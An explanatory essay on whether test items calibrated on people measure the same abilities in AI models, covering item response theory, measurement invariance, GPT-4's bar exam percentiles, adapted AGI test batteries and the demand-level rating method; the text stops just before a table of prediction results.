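# Using human test items to measure AI: the views of psychometricians and AI evaluation researchers

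## What does a human test item measure, and why give it to a machine?

Human test items are the questions and tasks in school exams, IQ tests and professional licensing exams. Testing organisations write them for people, try them out on people and interpret each person's answers by comparing them with other people's. AI researchers have also used them for more than twenty years. They give the questions to a computer system, count the right answers, and often report the result as they would for a human candidate, as a grade, a percentile or a pass. Specialists disagree about whether the score means the same thing for a machine as for a person, and understanding their disagreement requires a little measurement theory.

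The specialists come from both AI and psychology. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who wrote *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), is director of research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a professor, on partial leave, at the Universitat Politècnica de València. Ryan Burnell works between AI and cognitive psychology. Burnell was at the Leverhulme Centre from 2021 to 2023, then moved to the Alan Turing Institute in London, and was a research scientist at Google DeepMind by March 2026, when *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) introduced a new framework for testing AI. Others are psychometricians, who study how to measure psychological qualities. Patrick Kyllonen is a distinguished presidential appointee at ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Luning Sun is research director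 of The Psychometrics Centre at the Cambridge Judge Business School, and David Stillwell is its academic director. Sun, Stillwell and Hernández-Orallo worked together across the two fields on *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

### Items, constructs and calibration

An item is a single question or task that a marker scores on its own. One item from New York State's Grade 8 science exam asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron as it melts. The pupil chooses among four options: the particles gain mass, contain less energy, move faster or grow in volume. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) gave this item to a computer program. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, they point out that answering it requires knowing a scientific fact (particles move faster at higher temperatures) and a piece of common sense (melting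 something means heating it), and combining the two.

The examiner uses this item about iron to find out how well the pupil understands school science, which no one can observe directly. Psychometricians call such a quality a construct, and other examples include reasoning, reading comprehension and extraversion. The answer to any one item is weak evidence about a construct, since a pupil may guess right or misread the question, so tests pool many items. A test has high reliability if repeated measurements give consistent results. Its validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct.

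A test can lose validity by measuring something outside its construct or by covering too little of it. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Kyllonen describes a mathematics test on which the score also depends on reading a diagram, so the test penalises pupils for poor sight. Vocabulary is a useful indicator of verbal ability, but a test of vocabulary alone would leave out the ability to follow a paragraph.

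Before using items in a test, designers calibrate them by estimating each item's difficulty and other properties from the answers of a sample of test takers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe this process for a personality test aimed at English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. The designers choose the constructs, here five personality traits, and write items whose answers should vary with them. They give the items to a sample from the target population and fit a statistical model to estimate how closely each item follows its trait. Then they revise the items and repeat the process, holding some data back to avoid keeping items that worked only by chance.

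On this approach, an item's difficulty depends on both the item and the population taking it. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is very hard for people to do in their heads but trivial for a pocket calculator.

Human test scores are also informative because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman noted in 1904. According to Kyllonen, the main models descended from Spearman's work all include a general factor that accounts for 30 to 70% of the variation between people in any test score. In PISA, the OECD's international survey of school pupils, scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9. An examiner can therefore learn something about a person's arithmetic from a reading test. These correlations come from samples of people, so researchers have to measure them again for any other kind of test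 taker.

### Norms and percentiles

A raw score means little by itself, so testers publish norms, the distribution of scores in a reference group. A candidate at the 90th percentile did better than about 90% of that group. If the group changes, so does the percentile, even though the candidate's answers are the same.

The best-known AI example is a bar exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4, a language model, scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, which put it around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace that percentile. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The closest match was a chart for the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most February candidates failed in July and are retaking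 the exam. On the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. Martínez calculated where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups of candidates.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | not given | not given |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
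| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The two lower rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal distribution, and Martínez's abstract puts the last whole-exam figure at the 48th percentile, not the 45th. Martínez also questions how the graders arrived at the essay marks. But GPT-4's score is 298 throughout the "whole exam" column, and the percentile varies with the group it is compared with. That score is very good among people who are mostly resitting the exam and middling among people qualified to practise law.

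### Predicting the answer to one item

Norms deal in whole scores. Item response theory is a family of models that predict the chance of a correct answer to a particular item from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest useful version needs one number for the person and one for the item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The chance is about 0.73 for a person one unit above the item's difficulty, about 0.88 for two units above, and about 0.27 for one unit below. More elaborate versions of the formula add a number for how sharply an item separates strong candidates from weak ones, and another for lucky guesses.

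Once a tester has calibrated the items' difficulties, they can estimate a new person's ability from whichever of those items the person took, so two people can take different tests and still receive comparable scores. In this simple model, the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the number the person got right.

The method works only if the difficulties hold for the new test taker. The general form of this requirement is measurement invariance: test takers with the same ability have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues state it in the form that the psychometrician William Meredith gave it in 1993. With X for the answers, y for a level of the construct, g for a group and F for the distribution of answers, the condition is

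F(X | y, g) = F(X | y)

for every level and every group. In words, once the tester knows the ability, learning the group adds nothing to the prediction.

Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning when it is easier or harder for one group than for another at the same level of ability. For example, pupils who have never seen cricket may struggle with an arithmetic problem about cricket scores even though they can do the arithmetic as well as anyone. Testing for differential item functioning requires comparing test takers of equal ability, because a gap between two groups' average scores may exist only because one group is better at arithmetic.

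### Two items and a machine

Suppose a test has two items, with difficulties of −1 and +1. A person of ability 0 has a 0.73 chance of answering the easy item correctly and a 0.27 chance on the hard one, so the expected total is 1. A machine with those chances reversed has the same expected total. A tester who looks only at totals will put the machine at ability 0, and the model's predicted chance of a correct answer will then be wrong by 0.46 on each item. For the machine, the easy item behaves as if its difficulty were +1 and the hard item as if it were −1. Both items function differently for the machine than for people, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel in the total.

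They do not cancel in the item-by-item record. Under the model, about 88% of people who get exactly one of these two items right should have got the easy one, compared with 12% for the machine. The 88% is the same for weak and strong candidates because ability drops out of the ratio.

The errors also do not cancel if the mix of items changes. On ten items of difficulty −1, the machine's expected score is about 2.7 correct answers, which corresponds to an ability of −2. On ten items of difficulty +1, its expected score is about 7.3, which corresponds to an ability of +2. The person's estimated ability is near 0 on both tests, so the choice of items determines whether the machine ranks above or below the person.

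The example is invented and extreme, but the GPT-4 results include a faintly similar case. The model scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American high-school mathematics contest, and only 30 on the AMC 10, the version for younger pupils. That gap amounts to about five questions, so it could easily be chance.

### The appeal of human tests

AI has its own tests, called benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a scoring rule on which developers compete. Hernández-Orallo writes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that systems repeatedly reach superhuman scores on a benchmark, then fail on tasks slightly outside it, and researchers replace it with another. Human tests look solid by comparison, but Hernández-Orallo argues against using them on AI, while granting that it "might seem a good idea".

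Human tests appeal to AI evaluators partly because psychologists have already developed and studied so many of them. Kyllonen traces ability testing from samples of school tasks, such as spelling, through the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force tried to build a test for every mental function it could think of. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets that researchers had gathered over almost a century, and arranged human abilities in three layers, with a general factor at the top and eight broad abilities beneath it. Many of the tests are cheap or free. ETS assembled a kit covering 46 narrower abilities in the 1970s, and the International Cognitive Ability Resource, a project that Sun directs, is open source. An evaluator who uses existing tests gets items of known difficulty for people, a human comparison group, and evidence about how the scores relate to other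 outcomes in people's lives. Wang and colleagues emphasise that evidence most, because no one can test a general-purpose AI system on every task its users will think of, and constructs such as reasoning have a record of predicting how people do on new tasks. However, they propose adopting the methods of psychometrics, not necessarily its existing tests.

The other attraction of human tests is that people outside the field can understand the results. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Few outsiders could say whether that was a good score, but most have some idea of what it takes to pass the bar exam.

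Both attractions applied to Aristo, a question-answering program that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle began building in 2014. Clark and colleagues chose school science exams partly because so many of the field's successes were on tests that AI researchers had made themselves. The first version of Aristo got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right on a test for fourth-graders. The best AI system of 2016 scored 59.3% on the Grade 8 exam, and Aristo scored 91.6% in 2019. New York counts an overall score above 85% as meeting its standards "with distinction", but the team called the comparison somewhat loose because a pupil's result includes laboratory work.

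It was also loose because Aristo took only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, roughly a quarter of the Grade 8 exam. Aristo still scored 93.3% on such questions from the 2017 to 2019 exams, which were not part of the project's data. A version given the answer options but not the question got 38% across the team's whole collection of science questions, where guessing would give 25%, so most of the success did depend on having the question. When the researchers added four more wrong options to each question, picked to fool the program, and retrained it, scores fell by about 10%. Clark and colleagues thought Aristo probably did not answer questions as a person would.

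By 2023, exam results had become a way to announce an AI product. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on about thirty academic and professional exams, using past papers and commercial practice material, and hired contractors with grading experience to mark the formal essays. Some questions were in the model's training data, so the company scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower figure. GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, but only between the 8th and 22nd on AP English Literature, an exam for high-school students. It would be unusual for one person to get both results, even allowing for the different groups who take the two exams. In the report that gave these results, OpenAI also described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

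Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use human tests to measure AI. *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human test batteries to ten areas of ability from the tradition that Carroll's work helped to found, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also propose to describe what AI systems can do in relation to human cognitive abilities.

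## Do items calibrated on people measure the same abilities in AI?

Researchers debated this question long before language models could pass exams. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", a research programme under which an artificial agent is intelligent if and only if it does well on all established, validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. In *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) object that some people, such as Stephen Hawking, would do badly on some of these tests.

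Douglas Detterman, who studies human intelligence, made a more practical proposal after IBM's Watson program won the television quiz Jeopardy!. In *A challenge to Watson*, Detterman (2011) offered to put together a battery of tests that would give a computer an IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could give the computer data and then add algorithms to organise it. At the second, they had to supply every algorithm before the data, and the computer had to organise the information by itself, as people do. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

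Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that someone already had. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe had published a program of about 960 lines, written for a third-year student project, which scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program recognised a few common question formats. It checked number series against a set of rules, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or the Fibonacci sequence, and it looked up word questions in a list of 25,143 words. For formats it could not handle, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing.

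Dowe and Hernández-Orallo did not think the program was intelligent, so they concluded that the tests were wrong for machines. If Detterman's colleagues picked tests that the program would fail, they would be choosing them based on what current software cannot do, as websites do when they use distorted letters to keep out bots, and they would have to choose again as software improved.

The two authors' more basic objection was that testers cannot calibrate items for machines in the usual way, because nobody knows what a representative sample of machines would be. A programmer can build a machine that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones. The general factor has the same problem, because it also depends on a population.

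Hernández-Orallo had already tried to define item difficulty without a human sample. His C-test, developed in the 1990s, consists of series to complete, and the difficulty of each depends on the length of the shortest program that generates it. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. However, the 2003 program also did slightly better than people on the C-test, so defining difficulty mathematically did not prevent a specialised program from scoring well.

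Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found the same specialisation in their 2016 review, *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, which examined about thirty programs dating back to the 1960s. Very few could take more than one kind of test, and many had part or most of the solution built in. A person who does well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the rule behind a grid of patterns, will probably do well on many other reasoning tasks, but a program written for the matrices could generally solve only those.

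### Six reasons against direct use

In the 2021 OECD chapter, Hernández-Orallo gave six reasons against using human tests directly on AI. General-purpose models have since weakened two of them. One was that a single person can do well on many tests, whereas "AI can do A and B" usually meant that one system did A and another did B. GPT-4, a single system, took about thirty exams. The other was that people are embodied agents, while many AI systems were only components. Leading models now work as agents, though mostly without bodies.

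It is still hard to define the test taker when an AI is tested. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The higher score may be the fairer comparison because people keep their train of thought during a test, but examiners don't have to choose between such setups for human candidates.

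Three more of the reasons still apply in some form:

- **Preparation for the test.** Developers can build a system for a particular test. *A Definition of AGI* warns that AI companies sometimes train on material very similar to the test questions, and advises evaluators to reword them. People practise too, but Besold and colleagues note that practice raises human scores only to a limited extent.
- **Resources.** AI systems and people use very different amounts of data and computing power, and AI systems often depend on human work, such as labelling data, that the score leaves out.
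- **New abilities.** AI systems can have abilities that people lack, and a battery written for people may have no items for them.

Human tests also lack measurement invariance outside the human population, which means that people and machines of equal ability may not have the same distribution of answers. Hernández-Orallo adds that the tests can lack it even among people, when not all of them are adults. More capable models do not solve this problem and can make it harder to study. If a model answers every item correctly, there is no variation in its answers that researchers could use to check how the items function.

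In the same 2021 chapter, Hernández-Orallo claimed that language models with good exam results were not robust to minor variations of the questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the weakness may be milder now. Either way, it distinguishes models from people only if people answer the same variants more consistently.

### Population mismatch and construct mismatch

Wang, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned in 2023 against assuming that a human test works the same way on AI. They gave two main reasons. First, changes that hardly affect people, such as reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire, can substantially change a language model's answers. Second, an indicator of an ability in people may not indicate it in AI. People who process information quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but small language models usually run faster than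 large ones without being more intelligent. Wang and colleagues suggest checking each item for differential item functioning when evaluators need one test for both people and AI.

Sühr and colleagues take a harder line in a paper first circulated in 2025 and revised in May 2026. They want evaluators to stop reading scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in AI, for two reasons. One is population mismatch, which arises because the test's designers calibrated the items on people, and a language model does not belong to that population. The other is construct mismatch, which means that the quality being tested may not exist in the model or may take a different form. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

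As their worked example, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with published results from 470 people. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In people, it has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. A loading measures how closely the answers follow a trait, and its square is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness therefore explained 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item. In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. They also had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

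Average scores would not reveal the difference. People's averages on this questionnaire are often near the middle of the five-point scale. Agreement raises the score on some items and lowers it on others, so a model that gives every item the same answer can also average near the middle.

The study by Sühr and colleagues is better evidence about personality tests than about ability tests. It treats 100 runs of a single model from 2023 as a population, which they accept is disputable. Personality items also have no right answers. On an ability test, a model that multiplies two numbers correctly has at least shown that it can produce the product, whatever population it belongs to. But calibration on people cannot establish whether the model will also manage the other tasks that a person with the same score would manage.

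### The case for adapted human tests

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the literature on human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to use that literature. They argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test for it should start from the best-supported account of human abilities. They choose Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on John Carroll's arrangement of human abilities in layers. Kevin McGrew, a co-author, specializes in the theory.

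Each of the ten abilities they test has a weight of 10%. Their results from October 2025, with each ability scored out of 10, were:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
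| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now out of date, but the profile shows the method's main advantage. GPT-5 would have scored full marks on a mathematics exam, and that score would not have revealed that it could not store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can hide such a gap by giving a model a very long input, which uses working memory in place of long-term memory. Testing each ability separately reveals the substitution. It also answers part of the invariance objection, because the evaluator does not have to assume that a model strong in one ability will be strong in another.

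The total score is easier to criticise than the profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averaging the scores in ways that penalise uneven results. The choice of average greatly affects the result. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They say other weightings could be reasonable and the total could mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

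A second objection concerns the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. Evidence for the theory does not validate those decisions. *A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks and examples but leaves people to do their own grading, so their scores for the same system may differ. It also lacks a set of calibrated items to put test takers on one scale.

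Hernández-Orallo objects to the ten abilities themselves. A classification based on human scores can group two different abilities merely because they correlate in people, and can separate similar ones because people use different mechanisms for them. For example, *A Definition of AGI* gives speed a tenth of the total score, but Wang and colleagues doubt that speed has anything to do with intelligence in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they set out to measure whether AI matches a well-educated adult, and such an adult can do simple things quickly. That is a fair defence of the score as a comparison with people, but it does not show that speed is a sign of intelligence in a machine.

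### Do people and models find the same items hard?

If items measure the same ability in people and models, models should tend to fail the ones that people fail. Comparisons so far give mixed results. On GRE items, language models showed no clear decline in accuracy as the items became harder for people. A model that gets nearly everything right would show the same pattern, so this result is most informative when the model still makes many mistakes. On competition mathematics, models tended to be less accurate on problems with higher human difficulty ratings (a correlation of about −0.52), but the ratings left almost three quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

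The closest agreement comes from a study of college algebra. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) compared item difficulties estimated from language models' answers with estimates from students. The correlation was 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4, both now old models. Even with a correlation of 0.87, individual items can be harder or easier for models than for students. If difficulties have a standard deviation of one unit on the scale used in item response theory, the typical discrepancy is about half a unit, which would move a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 62% or 38%. Some of that discrepancy will be estimation error.

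Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models could stand in for students when testers try out new items. Other researchers instruct models to imitate particular kinds of people for similar purposes. Those studies test how well a model imitates, and provide little evidence about its own ability. A model that adds fractions incorrectly while playing a struggling pupil may still be able to add them correctly.

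### Is there a general factor in AI?

In 2012 Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought it unclear whether machines had a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. It explained 65.6% of the variance, which is within the range of 30 to 70% that Kyllonen gives for people.

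The general factor in language models may not be the one found in people, even though it explains a similar percentage of the variance. A general factor summarises how the members of a sample differ, and language models differ in ways that people do not. Some have had far more training than others, which tends to raise all their scores together. Suppose every test score correlated at 0.81 with the amount of training and the scores had nothing else in common. One factor would then explain about 65.6% of the variance (0.81 squared), and it would measure the amount of training. Sühr and colleagues raise the same possibility about correlations between benchmarks.

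Factor analysis results also depend on the sample of models. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few original ones, so they are closer to a few large families than to thousands of unrelated individuals. The number of factors can change with the models and tasks. Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two co-authors analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. To establish that people and models share a factor, researchers would need to show that the same items load on it to a similar degree in both groups.

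### Calibrating on models alone

Evaluators could estimate item difficulties from the answers of AI models alone. This removes the mismatch between people and machines, but the items may still function differently from one model to another. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's overall score, but it would be absurd to say that the model had become more intelligent in general.

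Difficulties estimated from models can also change with the language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by giving about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks and estimating the item difficulties separately in each language. Some languages are harder for models overall, so the researchers used the most stable quarter of the items to put the languages on a common scale. They then checked whether each remaining item was unusually easy or hard compared with its English version.

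On MMLU, an average of 31.8% of the items shifted significantly, from 21% in the least affected language to 69% in Swahili. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average was 48.3%. Across both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of answering an affected item correctly by roughly 38 percentage points. Dhar and colleagues conclude that testers should find the affected items and retranslate or remove them. They tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the largest models may show a different pattern.

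## How else could an AI system's abilities be measured?

Hernández-Orallo wants to keep the idea of an ability but stop defining it through a sample of people. *The Measure of All Minds* calls this programme universal psychometrics. It aims to measure the abilities of any person, animal or machine on scales that do not depend on who else took the test.

*Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, a paper Hernández-Orallo published the same year, applies the idea to AI research and sorts the field's usual tests into three kinds. In the first, people judge the system, as in the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In the second, the system works through a set of problems. In the third, it competes against opponents, as in chess. All three are task-oriented, because they score performance on the task itself. Ability-oriented evaluation uses the results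 to estimate more general qualities, which evaluators can then use to predict performance on tasks they have not tested.

A task is a particular thing to do, such as translating a Spanish contract. A skill is proficiency at one kind of task, usually gained through practice, such as translating legal Spanish. An ability, such as verbal comprehension, affects performance on many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Skills are often good evidence of abilities in people but may not be in machines, as the student program that took IQ tests in 2003 showed.

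### Why benchmark scores predict so little

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Someone who knows only that score has to assume the model has a 79.8% chance of solving each problem, however easy or hard it is. The score is also a poor guide to performance on other mathematics benchmarks. In the *Nature* version, published under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that problems in real use may be harder or easier than those in the benchmark.

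An IQ score is similar to a rank because it depends on how other people perform, whereas a thermometer gives the same reading for a cup of tea whatever else is in the room. Zhou and colleagues want scales like the Kelvin scale, which also has a true zero, so that a demand of 6 is twice a demand of 3.

To build such a scale, evaluators need a way to define difficulty without counting who succeeds. Hernández-Orallo's C-test did this with a measure from algorithmic information theory, the length of the shortest program. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. A short program may still take a very long time to run, so the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes running time:

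complexity = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

By Levin's measure, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30 (20 plus the base-2 logarithm of 1,024). Levin also described a search method that tries programs in order of complexity, so each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the work of finding the answer. An item's difficulty can then be defined by how much searching its solution takes, without reference to any test taker.

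This works well for artificial puzzles but is hard to extend to ordinary questions. The values depend on the programming language, which matters most for short items, and finding the shortest program is often impractical. It is also unclear what program would represent the difficulty of a question about contract law. Zhou and colleagues, whose team includes Hernández-Orallo, considered generating reasoning problems of increasing complexity to calibrate their scales, but decided against it because each type of problem would have had its own scale, with no way to compare the scales.

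### Publishing results item by item

Evaluators can report results in more detail before they agree on a scale. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The system was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would produce a much higher accuracy figure. In a milder case, GPT-4's overall bar exam percentile hid the gap between its multiple-choice and essay results.

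Averages can also mislead when AI systems are compared with people. One system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace the radiologists, even though the item-level results suggest using both.

Burnell and colleagues recommend four practices:

1. Break results down by the features of the items that are likely to affect performance, and explain how any averages were chosen.
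2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with them.
3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each item.
4. Publish the details of each item, including its labels.

A total score doesn't show which items a system fails. With a record of every answer, an outsider can label the items by difficulty, or by a feature the original evaluators never considered, and see where the success rate drops. This doesn't require running the system again, which can be expensive.

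A 2018 analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Burnell and colleagues pointed to one good example, HELM, a language-model benchmark whose developers released results for every item. In its official guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes, has since asked evaluators to report their methods, the model's settings, and the uncertainty in their results. For example, a score of 83% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. But the guidance's list of minimum disclosures does not include item-by-item results.

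The guidance also conflicts with the fourth recommendation. AAIMES Network advises evaluators to keep a large share of test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Evaluators could partly resolve this by publishing a row for each private question, with its difficulty ratings and whether the system answered it correctly, but not its text. Outsiders could then estimate the system's abilities but not check the ratings.

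Developers have also been slow to change what they say benchmarks measure. GPQA is a set of expert-level science questions that depend mainly on knowledge, but Zhou and colleagues found developers citing it as evidence of reasoning, including in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

### The demand-level method

Zhou and colleagues' four-step method is the most developed attempt to put ability-oriented evaluation into practice. Zhou's co-authors include Kyllonen and Sun, and Stillwell joined them for the *Nature* version.

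The team wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand that an item can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. A set of ten simple additions, marked right only if every answer is right, is harder than one addition but requires no more mathematical ability, so the amount of work has its own rubric.

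Each rubric has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example items per level. The levels correspond roughly to powers of ten. An item is at level 3 if a random sample of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who could answer it, but a sample of 100 would not, which means that about 0.3% to 3% of people could answer it. The team set the levels without testing thousands of people. For knowledge, they used education statistics as a guide, and levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

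GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, assigned each item a level on each rubric. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings. The collection of rated items is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

Several of the benchmarks consist of human test items, and the ratings show how much of each ability those items require. Chinese civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made substantial demands on most of the other abilities. Questions from the GRE and the GMAT, a business school admission test, required little of any ability.

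**Estimating abilities.** The team ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level, separately for each rubric. Most items make several demands at once, so a model may fail a level-2 reasoning item because it also requires level-5 medical knowledge. To limit this problem, the plot for reasoning at level 2 includes only items on which no other demand is above 2. The team then fitted a curve to each plot:

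P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(slope × (demand − ability)))

This curve has almost the same form as the item response formula, but the difficulty comes from a rubric instead of other test takers' answers. The model's ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. In practice, the team calculates ability from the area under the curve, which gives nearly the same number when the model almost always succeeds on the easiest items.

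Llama's average score on the roughly 3,800 items in that plot was 62%. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 item, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level wouldn't change, so its estimated ability would stay the same.

**Predicting success on a new item.** The evaluator has the new item rated and compares its demands with the model's abilities. One real item in the collection is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on all 18 scales. Using the curve with a slope of 1, its chance of meeting each demand would be:

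| Demand level | What the item requires at this level | Chance of meeting each demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Applied science knowledge, which includes medicine | 27% |
| 4 | Natural science knowledge | 50% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness | 73% |
| 2 | Six demands, including quantitative reasoning | 88% |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does not know | 95% |
| 0 | Five demands, including spatial reasoning | 98% |

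Zhou and colleagues' simplest predictor combines these 18 chances with the chance of guessing the answer:

prediction = [(sum of each chance to the power r) / 19]^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is an ordinary average, and smaller values of r give more weight to the lowest chances. An r of 0.25 was best at telling successes from failures. If the answer is impossible to guess, the formula gives this model a 66% chance of success.

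That prediction looks too high for a model with only a 27% chance of having the medical knowledge the item requires. Raising the model's applied science ability from 4 to 6 increases the prediction to only 69%, because the other 17 demands dilute the change. The formula is useful for seeing how abilities and demands combine, but its probabilities are often fairly inaccurate.

The team's main predictor is a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs are an item's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. It learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure.

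### How accurate are the ratings and predictions?

Five of the authors rated 900 items by hand, with three people rating each item, and discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is generally considered good, their agreement averaged 0.83 before the discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, and its lowest figure for any rubric was 0.75.

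However, the index can be high even when raters consistently disagree. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differed by one level would score about 0.83, even though one level represents a tenfold difference in how many people could answer the item. Some errors were also large. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied science knowledge, while the human consensus was 0.

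To judge the predictions, the team used a measure called AUROC. Take one item that a model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first item the better chance. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The team compared the demand-level predictor with two others that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a language model trained for the purpose. These are the averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

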